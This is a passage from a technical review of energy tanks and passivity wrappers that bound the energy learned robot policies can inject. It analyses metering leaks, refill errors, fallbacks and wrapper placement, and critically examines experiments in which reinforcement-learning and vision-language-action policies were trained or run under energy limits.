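3. Between samples, each command behaves as the energy calculation assumes.
4. The wrapper can change or withhold a command in time, and nothing downstream overrides it.
5. Whatever the machine does when the wrapper withholds a command is itself passive.

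Let $W$ be the work that all the motors have done on the robot so far, and $\hat W$ the work that the meter has recorded. Integrating the arm's power balance gives

$$E(t) - E(0) \le W + \int_0^t F^\top\dot x\,ds.$$

An arm has a limited range of motion, so its potential energy has a lowest value, and we can set the zero there so that $E$ is never negative. Suppose the meter misses at most $\delta$, so that $W \le \hat W + \delta$, and the wrapper lets the recorded work exceed the budget $e_0$ by at most one step's overdraft $s$. The energy that the robot has given to the world is then bounded:

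$$-\int_0^t F^\top\dot x\,ds \le E(0) + e_0 + s + \delta.$$

The guarantee holds whether the network is well trained, broken or malicious. A fixed error $\delta$ has the same effect as a slightly larger budget, but if $\delta$ keeps growing while the machine runs, there is no bound.

### Energy that bypasses the meter

Suppose a tank counts only the work done by an arm's seven joint motors, but the policy also controls a gripper and a wheeled base. Each time the gripper closes with 40 N over 5 cm, it does 2 J of work that the tank doesn't count, and it can do this any number of times. A 60 kg base moving at 0.5 m/s has 7.5 J of kinetic energy. If the base drives forward while the arm's joints hold still, the hand pushes on whatever is in front of it, but the tank counts no work because the joint velocities are zero. If the policy can also switch on a power drill, it controls another energy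 source that the tank doesn't count.

*Whole-Body Control of a Mobile Manipulator for Passive Collaborative Transportation* (2022) instead measures power at the contact. Its tank tracks energy using the external force times the desired velocity, so it doesn't matter whether the wheels or the joints produce the motion. But a force sensor at the hand would not register the base hitting someone's leg.

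Energy can also enter through software that corrects the policy's commands. Gravity compensation is passive, and so can stay outside the tank, only if the weight it cancels is fixed. Suppose the policy can change the payload value, and sets it to 2 kg while the hand rises half a metre with nothing in the gripper, then back to zero on the way down. The compensation pushes the hand up with an extra 19.6 N during the rise, so the motors add 9.8 J per cycle that the tank doesn't record.

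Coriolis compensation causes a less obvious leak. Many controllers cancel the term $C\dot q$ in the arm's equation of motion so that the joints don't disturb each other. With the usual choice of $C$, this supplies the power $\tfrac12\dot q^\top\dot M\dot q$, which is positive when the arm's inertia grows. Take a shoulder turning at 2 rad/s while the elbow straightens and the arm's inertia about the shoulder rises from 1 to 2 kg·m². The compensation keeps the speed at 2 rad/s, so the energy of the turn rises from 2 J to 4 J. Now the policy slows the shoulder to 1 rad/s, folds the arm and speeds up again:

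| Stage | Work by the compensation | Work by the policy's torques |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten at 2 rad/s | +2 J | 0 |
| Slow to 1 rad/s | 0 | −3 J |
| Fold at 1 rad/s | −0.5 J | 0 |
| Speed up to 2 rad/s | 0 | +1.5 J |

The arm ends where it started, but a refilling tank that meters only the policy's torques has gained 1.5 J, which came from the compensation. To prevent this, the tank has to meter the total torque, including every correction the software adds, except for terms separately known to be passive.

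Some designs leave parts of the controller outside the tank. *Offset-Free Patient-Torque Estimation for a Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Cao, Tang and Li, 2026) simulates a tank that counts only the corrective torque. It leaves out the torque calculated from the planned motion, the actuator's inner control loop and any communication delay. The paper states that this bounds one channel and doesn't certify the robot and patient together as passive.

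### Commanded and delivered torque

The exact energy update multiplies a held torque by the displacement of the joint. Folkertsma and Stramigioli calculate the torque from the motor current and a known motor constant. They don't use electrical power because much of it becomes heat. The position sensor must also be on the motor. If a flexible transmission connects the motor to the joint, the motor can do work by winding up the transmission while a sensor on the joint registers no motion. With the sensor on the motor, the energy update includes that work, and the transmission counts as another passive part of the robot.

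In the knee exoskeleton, the torque delivered to the joint can exceed the torque commanded. The motor drives the joint through a spring, and an inner loop adjusts the motor until the spring carries the requested torque. When Cao and colleagues simulated the motor and spring explicitly, 73.0 N·m reached the joint despite a 60 N·m limit on the command. The inner loop overshot a sudden change by about 43% at every bandwidth they could design for, and neither of two simple rules for lowering the command limit kept the delivered torque within 60 N·m. If the joint were turning at 2 rad/s at the peak, it would receive 146 W, while a meter using the commanded torque would record 120 W.

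Another exoskeleton controller, *ATP* (2026), treats imperfect torque tracking as a source of energy and gives it a separate tank. A second tank covers the observer, the software that estimates the robot's state. When the first tank is empty and can't cover the unexpected power, the controller stops tracking the requested torque. This limits the energy that tracking errors can add, but the designers had to know the equations of both components.

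Rounding in a position encoder with resolution $\Delta q$ can make the recorded work in one step wrong by up to $|\tau|\,\Delta q$, where $\tau$ is the torque. These errors cancel while the torque is constant, because the total recorded work then depends only on the first and last positions. They can add up when changes in torque are correlated with the rounding errors. For a torque of 20 N·m and a resolution of 0.0001 rad, the worst case is 2 mJ per step, or 2 J per second at 1,000 steps per second.

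Folkertsma and Stramigioli calculate upper and lower limits on the true energy. The limits drift apart because, in theory, the motor could be jittering inside a single encoder step and injecting energy continuously. Folkertsma and Stramigioli expect the problem to be far smaller with a realistic encoder. Software that always assumes the upper limit keeps the guarantee, but at 2 J per second it would empty a 10 J tank in five seconds, even if the arm did nothing. *Passivity-Based Analysis of Sampled and Quantized Control Implementations* (2018) reaches a similar result for controllers in general. Rounding adds a term for internally generated energy to the passivity inequality, and the term shrinks to zero as the rounding gets finer.

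### Errors that refill the tank

Suppose a meter records only 95 J of every 100 J that the motors put into the robot, but all of the 100 J that comes back when the robot brakes. After one cycle of speeding up and braking, the robot is where it started, and a refilling tank has changed by

$$-95 + 100 = +5\text{ J}.$$

Each cycle adds 5 J to the tank that never existed, so a tank that starts with 100 J holds 200 J after 20 cycles. Because the meter under-records outgoing energy, the motors can then inject $200/0.95 \approx 211$ J continuously. More cycles raise this figure without limit, so the machine is not passive, even though every reading is within 5% of the true value.

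An error of the same size in both directions, such as one caused by a wrong motor constant, is much less harmful. If the meter also recorded only 95 J of the returning 100 J, the cycle would leave the tank unchanged. The motors could then never inject more than $100/0.95 \approx 105$ J, net of what they got back.

Lopsided errors can come from ordinary code. Suppose a 20 N force accelerates a 4 kg hand to 1 m/s and then brakes it to a stop, and the meter runs with a 20 ms step. If the meter multiplies the force by the speed at the start of each step, it uses too low a speed while the hand accelerates and too high a speed while it brakes. It records 1.8 J leaving the tank and 2.2 J returning, when both are really 2 J, so the tank gains 0.4 J per cycle. With a 1 ms step the gain is 0.02 J per cycle, which is still 3 J a minute because each cycle takes 0.4 s.

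Zanella and colleagues' no-refill rule removes this failure. With the 95% meter, every 100 J the motors inject lowers the tank by 95 J, and nothing refills it. The motors can inject at most $e_0/0.95$ in total, apart from the last step's overdraft, so the error enlarges the budget by about 5% and can't accumulate.

As with repeated lifting, every cycle needs new energy. With an accurate meter, ten cycles of 100 J out and back need a budget of 1,000 J instead of 100 J, and the policy could release all of it at once. The rule also makes sensor noise drain the tank steadily. If a joint holds 20 N·m while its encoder flickers between two neighbouring values, each upward flicker removes 2 mJ from the tank and the downward flickers don't restore it. At 50 upward flickers a second, the tank loses 0.1 J every second.

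A compromise is to credit only part of the returning energy. The knee exoskeleton's tank credits 80%. If a meter records a fraction $a$ of the outgoing energy and a fraction $b$ of the returning energy, and the tank credits a share $\eta$ of the latter, a closed cycle can't create energy as long as

$$\eta\,b \le a.$$

For the 95% meter, any $\eta$ up to 0.95 works. The meter with the 20 ms step has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1.1$, so a share of 0.8 is only just low enough. The designer therefore needs a reliable limit on the meter's errors. The no-refill rule, by contrast, works with any $a$ above zero, although a small $a$ makes the real budget much larger than the recorded one.

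Huang and colleagues go further than the no-refill rule and deduct the absolute value of the power, so braking also drains the tank. They scale each command so that the deduction never exceeds the energy left. But they calculate the power from the speed at the start of the step, so the formula, taken literally, deducts nothing for a push that starts from rest. With a 20 ms step, one 20 N push gives the 4 kg hand 0.02 J without draining the tank. A policy could wait for friction to stop the hand, push again, and repeat this indefinitely. With a 1 ms step, each push would add only 0.05 mJ, but the total would still be unlimited. Calculating the deduction from the displacement measured after each step fixes this.

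### Old commands and late corrections

Large policies are slow, so an old command often stays in force after the situation has changed. The energy accounting still holds if the wrapper runs at the motors' control rate, but it fails if the wrapper checks a command only when the policy sends one.

Suppose the 4 kg hand is moving at 0.25 m/s with an empty tank, and the policy commands a 20 N force against the motion. The rule for an empty tank allows the force because it brakes the hand. The hand stops after 50 ms, having returned 0.125 J to the tank. If the command persists for 200 ms in total, the same force then accelerates the hand backwards to 0.75 m/s, which takes 1.125 J, so the motors have injected a net 1 J even though the tank started empty. A wrapper that checks every millisecond would also supply energy for the reversal, but it would cut the force once the hand had used the 0.125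 J it had just returned. The wrapper also has to be on the motors' side of any network connection, or a lost message could leave the last command running. The PaCo-VLA shield of Cao, Li and You applies the same checks to proposals based on delayed information as to fresh ones.

Even a fast control loop can let a lot of energy through if it uses the wrong formula. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* compared several methods on an arm controlled at 8 kHz. In one test, which included contact with a hard surface, unchecked stiffness changes added 1.75 J, and a passivity observer and damper still left a violation of 1.01 J. The paper attributes this to using continuous-time equations in a sampled controller. Filtering could reduce the violation but might also destabilize the loop.

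In the same test, an energy tank had a violation of 1.17 J. This figure is harder to interpret because the criterion compares the energy of the robot and its virtual springs with the energy supplied from outside, and leaves out the energy in the tank. Legitimately releasing energy the tank saved earlier therefore counts as a violation. The observer's result is better evidence of an implementation problem, although the exact energy update for held torques might have avoided part of it.

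### Withholding torque from an arm under gravity

Zero torque is the simplest passive fallback, but it can be a bad one. A 5 kg arm with its centre of mass 0.4 m above its lowest position stores 19.6 J. If the motors stop applying torque, the centre of mass can reach 2.8 m/s as the arm falls. The fall doesn't violate passivity, because the energy was already in $E$.

Folkertsma and Stramigioli tested what happens when an energy tank runs empty. A motor with a 5 J budget applied a constant torque to lift a 1 kg mass on a pulley. The budget ran out slightly below the expected half metre because of gearbox friction, but the mass didn't fall. Their rule blocks only commands that would inject energy. Once the mass starts to sink, the upward torque absorbs energy, so the rule allows it again. Pulling the mass down by hand refilled the tank, and the motor then lifted the mass until the tank was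 empty again.

The mass stayed up because the controller happened to keep pulling upwards. A policy that commanded zero torque or pushed down would have let it fall. Under the rule that sets every torque to zero, the mass would have fallen whatever the policy commanded. A fallback that doesn't depend on the policy needs mechanical brakes or gravity compensation outside the tank.

Compensating for the wrong weight doesn't break passivity as long as the weight is fixed, but the arm may move. If the gripper drops a 2 kg object and the compensation continues to support it, the arm rises, and the motors can add 19.6 J over a metre. For robots that take velocity commands, Folkertsma and Stramigioli set the velocity to zero instead. A stationary arm does no work, but an inner controller with an integral term may keep pushing against an obstacle.

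A more elaborate wrapper also needs a fallback for its own failures. In simulation, Cao and colleagues tested an optimizer that looked for commands within limits on torque, speed and knee angle while an outside push drove the knee towards the end of its range. When they lowered the torque limit from 60 to 40 N·m, the optimizer found no solution in 17.7% of cycles, and at 20 N·m it found none in 49.7%. In those cycles the software used the unconstrained command, clipped to the torque limit. At 20 N·m the joint hit its mechanical stop at 8.11 rad/s, with about 15 J of kinetic energy. With a controller that used the same estimate of the patient's torque but only clipped its command, the joint never reached the stop. The study did not test an energy tank, but optimization methods that look for the closest passive command could also fail to find a solution if they include other hard limits.

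### Where to put the wrapper

A wrapper at the torque level works directly in front of the motors. It needs the final torques and assurance that the motors deliver them and hold them between samples, but it needs no information about how an inner controller computed them. A tank at this level also needs no model of the robot, though other energy limits may. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) filters torques to limit how much kinetic energy an arm carries towards a person. The filter needs the arm's inertia and how it changes with the arm's position, and its condition also includes the torque from outside contact. The paper tests the filter with an ordinary impedance controller, but the filter would accept torques from a network in the same way.

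Some robots accept only velocity commands, so a wrapper can edit the requested velocity but must leave the torques to the robot's own controller. Benzi and Secchi's tank works at this level and calculates power as the contact force times the desired velocity, so the designer has to know that the robot's controller follows the command closely. If the robot's hand is pushing against 20 N and the wrapper permits 0.1 m/s, the tank records 2 W. If the hand overshoots to 0.15 m/s, it delivers 3 W. Measuring the actual velocity would correct the record, but the wrapper would still have no direct control over the torque that caused the overshoot.

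The third option is to let the policy choose only the parameters of an impedance or admittance controller, as PaCo-VLA does. The wrapper can then calculate the cost of a change before allowing it. *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) does this for a virtual mass that grows at a rate of at most $\lambda$ for a time $\Delta t$. If the speed stays below $v_{\max}$, the change is passive as long as

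$$\tfrac12\lambda\,v_{\max}^2\,\Delta t \le V_t - \varepsilon.$$

Raising the virtual mass from 2 to 6 kg over one second, at speeds up to 0.5 m/s, requires 0.5 J above the tank's minimum. If the tank holds less than that, the controller can keep its old parameters, which is a much gentler fallback than zero torque. But the designer has to know the whole control law and be sure the robot follows it, because the energy calculation comes from that law.

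The target position also needs metering at this level. One method in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* changes only the stiffness and passes it to an ordinary impedance controller. Its proof treats the moving target as an outside port. In the contact test, the target kept moving into the hard surface for half a second, and the energy this added to the virtual spring counted as legitimate supply. That makes sense when a person sets the target, but an untrusted policy could supply unlimited energy through the same port without invalidating the proof.

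Many published tanks don't fit a policy that exposes only its actions, a point Zanella and colleagues make about tanks designed for a particular impedance controller or a hierarchy of controllers. In *A Passivity-based Approach for Variable Stiffness Control with Dynamical Systems*, for example, the tank refills with the power $\dot x^\top D\dot x$ that the controller's own damping removes, and supplies energy to a separate stiffness term. A network that outputs seven torques doesn't separate damping from stiffness, so the wrapper can't refill the tank with the damping power or fall back on the spring term. It can still measure the total power, which is all the basic tank requires.

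### How a policy can use its budget

The energy bound does not depend on the task, so a robot can satisfy it without ever moving, or by running out of energy halfway through the task. Cao and colleagues started their knee exoskeleton's tank with only 0.05 J to see how an empty tank would affect performance. The tank's energy never went negative, but the software scaled down the torque 2,441 times in 8 s, and the root-mean-square tracking error was 369 mrad, or about 21 degrees. In their main benchmark, the same kind of controller had an error of about 3 mrad.

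The wrapper also does not guarantee that the robot will settle anywhere. A conventional passive controller can be built so that its stored energy is lowest at the goal, and damping then brings the robot there. With a tank around an arbitrary policy, the stored energy is $E + V_t$, and its minimum is unrelated to the goal. A policy can swing a 4 kg hand back and forth at up to 0.5 m/s, taking 0.5 J from the tank to speed up and returning it when braking. This could continue forever if the tank refills and there is no friction, whereas a 10 J budget without refilling would end it after 20 swings.

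Califano and colleagues stress that the passivity requirement is unrelated to how well the robot performs its task. Until it is empty, the basic tank supplies energy whether or not the motion is useful. A policy that uses 9 J of a 10 J budget to shake the arm has 1 J left for the task or for lifting the arm off someone's hand.

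## Experiments with reinforcement learning inside an energy limit

A policy that uses up its energy budget shaking the arm may have been trained without any incentive to save energy. Engineers can put an energy tank around the policy after training, or run the tank during training so that the policy can adapt. Adding the tank afterward works on any finished network, including one that somebody else trained. Including it in training requires a new training run and changes how the policy behaves.

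### Wrapping a finished policy

Zanella and colleagues tried the first option on the door-opening policy whose task energy they had measured over 100 runs. A third party had trained the policy without an energy limit and published it online. It moves a simulated seven-joint arm by sending target joint velocities 50 times a second, which an inner controller turns into torques. The door's position changes every episode. When an external force disturbed the robot, the tank capped energy use at the budget, and the network did not need retraining.

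By construction, the tank would not have changed any command in the 100 runs used to set its energy budget. The wrapper could have reduced performance in the disturbed runs, but Zanella and colleagues report only the energy spent in them, not how often the door opened. The experiment confirms that the energy accounting works on an unfamiliar network, but it doesn't show how much performance suffers when the tank runs out. An arm that goes limp with the door half open may be a worse outcome than one that uses 20% more energy than usual.

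### Why the learner needs the tank level

Reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state $s_{k+1}$ depends only on the present state and action:

$$p(s_{k+1}\mid s_k, a_k) = p(s_{k+1}\mid s_k, a_k, \dots, s_1, a_1).$$

Most proofs that a learning algorithm converges to the best policy assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An energy tank breaks this assumption if the policy observes only joint angles and velocities. The tank's level depends on everything the robot has done since the episode began, and an empty tank can keep a command from reaching the motors. The same command from the same posture can therefore move the arm in one episode and do nothing in the next, and the policy can't tell the two cases apart.

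Suppose a fast route to a goal takes 1 J and earns 10 points, while a slow route takes 0.2 J and earns 6. When the robot has to choose, the tank holds 2 J half of the time and 0.5 J the other half. The fast route fails when the tank is low, so it earns only 5 points on average, and a learner that can't observe the tank level settles on the slow route. A learner that can observe it takes the fast route when the tank holds 2 J and the slow route otherwise, and averages 8 points.

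The first of Zanella and colleagues' two repairs is to add the tank level to the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, did this for safety budgets in general. Their budgets can only shrink, like the energy in a no-refill tank. If $e$ is the remaining budget and $\gamma$ the factor that discounts later costs, the lowest achievable cost $V^*$ satisfies

$$V^*(s,e) = \min_a\left(\tilde c(s,e,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V^*(s',e')\right).$$

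Here $\tilde c$ is the ordinary task cost while $e \ge 0$ and a large constant once the energy budget is exceeded. This is the Bellman equation, the basis of most reinforcement learning algorithms, with one extra variable. Sootla and colleagues could train one policy for a range of budgets by starting episodes with different ones, which would let a designer resize a tank without retraining. The large constant only discourages the policy from exceeding the budget, so a tank still has to enforce the limit at runtime. Zanella and colleagues caution that a policy with the larger state may need separate tuning to perform as well.

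Zanella and colleagues' second repair ends the episode when the tank empties. On a real robot, this would mean braking the joints and starting again with a full tank. They argue that ending the episode restores the Markov property without changing the state, because the policy never acts with an empty tank. But whether the episode ends still depends on the tank level, which the policy can't observe.

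*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same problem with a time limit that the learner can't observe. Identical states sometimes lead to the end of the episode and sometimes don't, and the learner's estimates average the two cases. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to the state. By the same argument, ending the episode when the tank empties restores the Markov property only if the policy also observes the tank level.

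A simulated hopping robot whose policy observed the remaining time learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the end of the episode, because nothing after that counted toward its reward. A policy that observes its tank level could similarly learn to use up the remaining energy in the last moments of a task, unless the reward penalizes energy use.

Ending an episode when the tank empties also restricts the choice of reward. If every step of a 500-step task earns −1, a policy that empties the tank after 20 steps scores −20 instead of −500. Zanella and colleagues require rewards that are never negative, so that the policy can't gain by running out of energy.

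### How a filter can hide violations

A safety filter, such as an energy tank, changes a policy's unsafe commands before they reach the machine. If the filter is active during training, the policy may get no sign that its commands were unsafe. For example, with a 2 W power limit and a hand moving at 0.2 m/s, the filter permits at most 10 N. Requests for 12 N and 100 N then have the same result and receive the same reward, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer the smaller one. This does no harm while the filter stays on, but the policy may come to depend on it.

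Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this dependence on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Their filter kept the drone's position, speed and tilt within bounds. The position bounds were slightly smaller than the path, so the filter had to intervene. They trained some policies without the filter and others with both the filter and a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

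| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Adding the filter to a finished policy reduced its return by about 10%, and training with the filter recovered more than half of that loss. However, a policy trained with the filter and a small penalty was nearly useless without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 mostly removed this dependence, although the unfiltered returns still varied widely. All the policies violated the bounds without the filter, so it was still needed even with a large penalty.

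Theory also supports keeping the filter on throughout. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually do as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. The proof requires the filter to pass every safe action unchanged and to follow a fixed rule that depends only on the current state and the proposed action. An energy tank fails the last condition if the state leaves out the tank's level, which is another reason to include the level.

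The proof compares the policy only with others that obey the rule, so the theorem holds even when the budget is too small for any of them to open the door. The proof also sets no limit on how long training takes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that policies learn to avoid unnecessary corrections.

### A pendulum with a budget

Zanella and colleagues tested training inside the limit on a simulated pendulum, a rod that a motor has to swing upright and hold there. If $\beta$ is the rod's angle above the horizontal and $\tau$ the motor torque, each step earns

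$$r = \frac{1}{1 + |\sin\beta - 1| + 0.1\,|\tanh\dot\beta| + 0.01\,|\tau|}.$$

The policy observed the rod's angle and speed but not the tank level, and the episode ended if the tank emptied. The reward was 1 when the rod stood upright without torque and $1/3$ when it hung still, so ending an episode early always reduced the total reward.

The experiment compared a learner with no energy limit to one with an energy budget, repeating the training with five random seeds. The budget was set from 100 runs of the fully trained unlimited policy, as in the door-opening test. Both learners reached about the same final return, but the limited one took longer because its episodes kept ending early. After training, both policies held the rod equally close to upright, but the limited policy used less energy and moved more smoothly.

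During training, the unlimited learner used up to almost 50 times as much energy as the limited one. Much of this ratio follows from the set-up, since the tank stopped every limited episode near the energy budget. The ratio mainly shows how much more energy unrestricted exploration can use than the finished policy needs. This matters for training on a real machine, where exploration can break things. But the budget came from a policy already trained without a limit, so an engineer using this procedure would first need a simulator or some other way to estimate the budget.

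The task also suits a tank that is never refilled. Once the rod is balanced it barely moves, so holding it up takes almost no energy, and a fixed budget can last indefinitely. A robot that wipes a table has no such resting point, so it keeps using energy for as long as it works.

### Four combinations in a blind maze

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, separated the effect of training with energy limits from the effect of enforcing them at runtime. This gives four combinations:

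| Name in the study | Energy limits in training | Layer at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Passivity-agnostic | No | No |
| Passivity-filtered | No | Yes |
| Passivity-aware | Yes | No |
| Passivity-ensured | Yes | Yes |

The robot has to find its way out of a maze by touch. The policy receives the hand's position and the contact forces and torques. It outputs a movement of up to 3 cm along each horizontal axis and two stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 N/m. An episode ends if the contact force exceeds 40 N. For the passivity-aware policies, it also ends if the tank empties or, in some versions, if energy is drawn from the tank too fast. The runtime layer was off during training, so it couldn't mask these violations.

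The reward is a penalty proportional to the distance from the exit, plus a bonus for getting out. Zanella and colleagues' argument implies that a policy stuck far from the exit might gain by breaking a limit and ending the episode. As a countermeasure, Zhang and colleagues use a second network that predicts violations and hands control to a recovery policy when the risk is high, but they don't test how well it offsets the incentive to end the episode early.

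The experiments used energy budgets of 4 to 10 J and flow limits of 0.3 to 0.7 W, with ten seeds for each setting. Tighter limits generally led to fewer successes during training, although the 10 J policies did better than those with no energy limit. The flow limits reduced success more than the budgets did. Force violations became rarer with smaller budgets and disappeared with flow limits. The policies may have become gentler, but the counts exaggerate any improvement because an episode that ends with an energy violation can't go on to produce a force violation.

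After training, Zhang and colleagues tested four settings without the runtime layer. For each they picked three of the ten seeds and ran 100 episodes per seed, under the same limits as in training:

| Energy limits | Successes per 100 episodes | Violations in 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 ± 0 | 0 |
| 8 J | 99.3 ± 0.9 | 2 (force) |
| 4 J | 91.3 ± 3.9 | 26 (tank) |
| 8 J and 0.7 W | 62 ± 40.1 | 7 (tank) |

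With both limits, 114 of the 300 episodes failed. Only seven were violations; in the other 107, the robot stayed within its limits but didn't get out. The mean of 62 successes per 100 episodes, with a spread of 40.1, implies that one of the three policies succeeded in only about 6 of its 100 episodes, while the other two did much better. Three seeds are too few to show how often this kind of training goes wrong.

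### What the maze's runtime layer did

Zhang and colleagues then gave all four kinds of policy the same 6 J energy budget and 0.5 W flow limit, and tested them in simulation with and without the runtime layer. Without the layer, the policies trained with no energy limit did worst because they kept exceeding the flow limit. With the layer, those policies succeeded in every run, and the policies trained with only a budget succeeded in nearly all of theirs. There were no energy violations with the layer, and only two force violations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer improves task completion.

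That conclusion depends on the scoring. Exceeding an energy limit ends the episode, so a run without the layer counts as a failure even if the robot would have reached the exit a few seconds later. The policies trained without energy limits had solved the maze in all 300 test episodes when energy use didn't count. The layer restored that success rate by preventing the violations that had been ending their episodes. The results better support the conclusion that the layer reduced success little, if at all, in this task. Testing whether it helps would require letting runs continue after a violation and counting violations and successes separately.

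The loss in performance may also be small partly because an empty tank only stops the policy from increasing the stiffness. The layer doesn't cut the torque, so the robot carries on with a spring of constant stiffness. However, the policy can still feed energy into the arm by moving the spring's anchor. According to the study's equations, the layer still limits the power to 0.5 W, but nothing limits the total energy. In principle, six minutes with an empty tank could add 180 J, thirty times the original budget. The layer therefore enforces a power limit more firmly than an energy budget, and the results don't show how the policies would perform if an empty tank cut off their energy completely.

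Training with energy limits reduced energy use. With the layer on, all the policies solved the maze, but those trained with a 4 J limit drained the tank most slowly and those trained without a limit drained it fastest. Most runs by the unlimited and 8 J policies finished in about 30 s, and the policies trained with lower limits took slightly longer on average.

The policies ranked in the same order by energy use on a real Franka Panda arm. Zhang and colleagues ran the best policy from each of the four settings three times, with the layer on and no further training. The only failure in the 12 runs happened at a turn in the maze, with the policy trained without energy limits. If all four policies were equally reliable, there would still be a one in four chance that a single failure would be that policy's. The trials therefore show that the policies can transfer to hardware, but not which kind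 is more reliable.

### Smooth trajectories and a tank

A tank intervenes less often if the policy's movements need less energy. Huang and colleagues combined a tank with movement primitives, which describe a whole trajectory as a weighted sum of smooth curves. The policy adjusts the weights instead of choosing each movement separately. They compared movement primitives and an ordinary step-by-step policy, each with and without a tank.

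Their tank deducts energy for braking as well as accelerating, so a 4 kg hand that speeds up to 0.2 m/s and stops again uses 0.16 J of the budget, twice what it would use with a no-refill tank. Hesitant motion therefore uses much more of the budget than smooth motion. Ten such starts and stops on the way to a goal use 1.6 J, while a single smooth movement at the same speed uses 0.16 J.

Of the four variants tested in simulated box pushing, the one with movement primitives and a tank learned quickly and steadily and had the lowest peak power. The step-by-step policy with a tank learned more slowly, and its results varied more. Without the tank, that policy was the least stable of the four. The remaining variant learned quickly but had occasional setbacks. Huang and colleagues describe it as a step-by-step policy in the text but list it as having movement primitives and no tank. This inconsistency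 makes it harder to separate the effect of the tank from that of the smooth trajectories.

The test in a real maze compared only the two variants with a tank:

| Measure | Movement primitives | Step-by-step policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89% | 60% |
| Peak contact force (95th percentile) | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Progress within the time limit (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.76 |

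Both variants had the same tank, so the difference in success is evidence for movement primitives, not for tanks. Huang and colleagues say that frequent interventions by the tank made the step-by-step policy hesitant and inefficient, which would be a drawback of the limit. But without a run of the same policy with the tank off, nobody can tell how many of its failures the tank caused. They also don't give the number of real runs behind the percentages.

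Huang and colleagues write that the tank reliably enforces the power budget, but the robot exceeded the power limit 2 to 3% of the time. Their formula scales commands using the commanded force, while power in the experiments is based on the force at the wrist, which can differ. The knee exoskeleton had a similar gap between commanded and delivered torque.

### Costs of the energy limit

While a policy stays within its energy budget and power limit, a tank adds almost no computation, since the software only does one multiplication and one subtraction for each joint.

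Once the robot reaches the energy limit, how much performance suffers depends on how the wrapper responds. Cutting all the torque usually ends the task. Scaling commands slows the robot down and can make it hesitate, while freezing the stiffness had little visible effect in Zhang and colleagues' maze. The drone's 10% loss comes from a different kind of filter, so it is weak evidence of how large the loss would be with a tank, and the maze and pendulum experiments don't provide that figure. A direct test would run one fully trained policy with several energy budgets, some below its task energy, and measure how much of the task it still completes.

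Training with the limit is often slower. The pendulum policy lost experience whenever its tank emptied, and Zhang and colleagues found that energy limits restricted exploration, especially early in training. If the limit makes the task physically impossible, the policy can't learn it.

A filter doesn't have to slow learning, though. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone reached 80% of its final return in a tenth as many steps when it trained with the filter and started every episode from a safe state. Each step took about five times as long to compute because the filter had to predict the drone's motion. The filter kept the drone in states where it could learn something useful, whereas a tank that ends the episode cuts the experience short. Starting with a large energy budget and shrinking it during training might preserve some of that experience. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward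 CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes Simmer, a method that schedules safety budgets during training and has improved safe exploration in experiments.

Some researchers include energy use in the training objective instead of enforcing a hard limit. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains a policy from demonstrations with an added energy penalty and tests it on 12 simulated tasks. It averages energy over successful runs only, so the average can change just because different runs succeed. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three approaches: ignoring energy, rewarding small commands, and setting a target for average power in watts. The target is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but an average doesn't limit any single run. If 99 runs use 4 J and one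 uses 100 J, the average is still below 5 J. Such training can still reduce how much an energy tank has to intervene.

Tuning takes effort whether the energy limit is applied during training or afterwards. Zhang and colleagues needed preliminary trials to find workable budgets and flow limits. Huang and colleagues had to strengthen parts of the reward before their step-by-step policy performed consistently in the maze. In *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, a larger tank would have reduced force jitter but allowed bigger jumps, and filtering the force would have distorted it and might have broken passivity. More elaborate wrappers have more settings. Cao and colleagues' wrapper for PaCo-VLA needs permitted ranges for the virtual mass, damping and stiffness, plus a damping margin and a tank capacity.

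## A passivity shield around a vision-language-action model

PaCo-VLA, by Cao and colleagues, puts an energy tank and several other checks around a vision-language-action model (VLA). Engineers build a VLA by adding an action output to a network pretrained on large collections of images and text. According to the survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), some VLAs select actions from a fixed set of tokens, as a language model selects words, while others produce continuous movements. Pretraining helps the robot follow instructions about unfamiliar objects, but it also makes the network large and slow.

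### Slow commands in contact

Many VLAs make up for their slowness by producing a chunk, a sequence of future actions computed from one observation. Agouzoul (2026) explains in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the robot carries on with the old chunk while the network computes the next one, so the new chunk is already out of date when it arrives. For one widely used model, the delay is about 31 ms on a local consumer graphics card and about 273 ms over a 4G connection to a distant server, or 13 control steps at 50 steps a second.

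Agouzoul simulated such delays for SmolVLA, a small VLA, on a benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks. Success fell from about 61% without delay to 10–12% with a 20-step delay. A small extra network that used the latest observation to correct every action kept success at about 58%.

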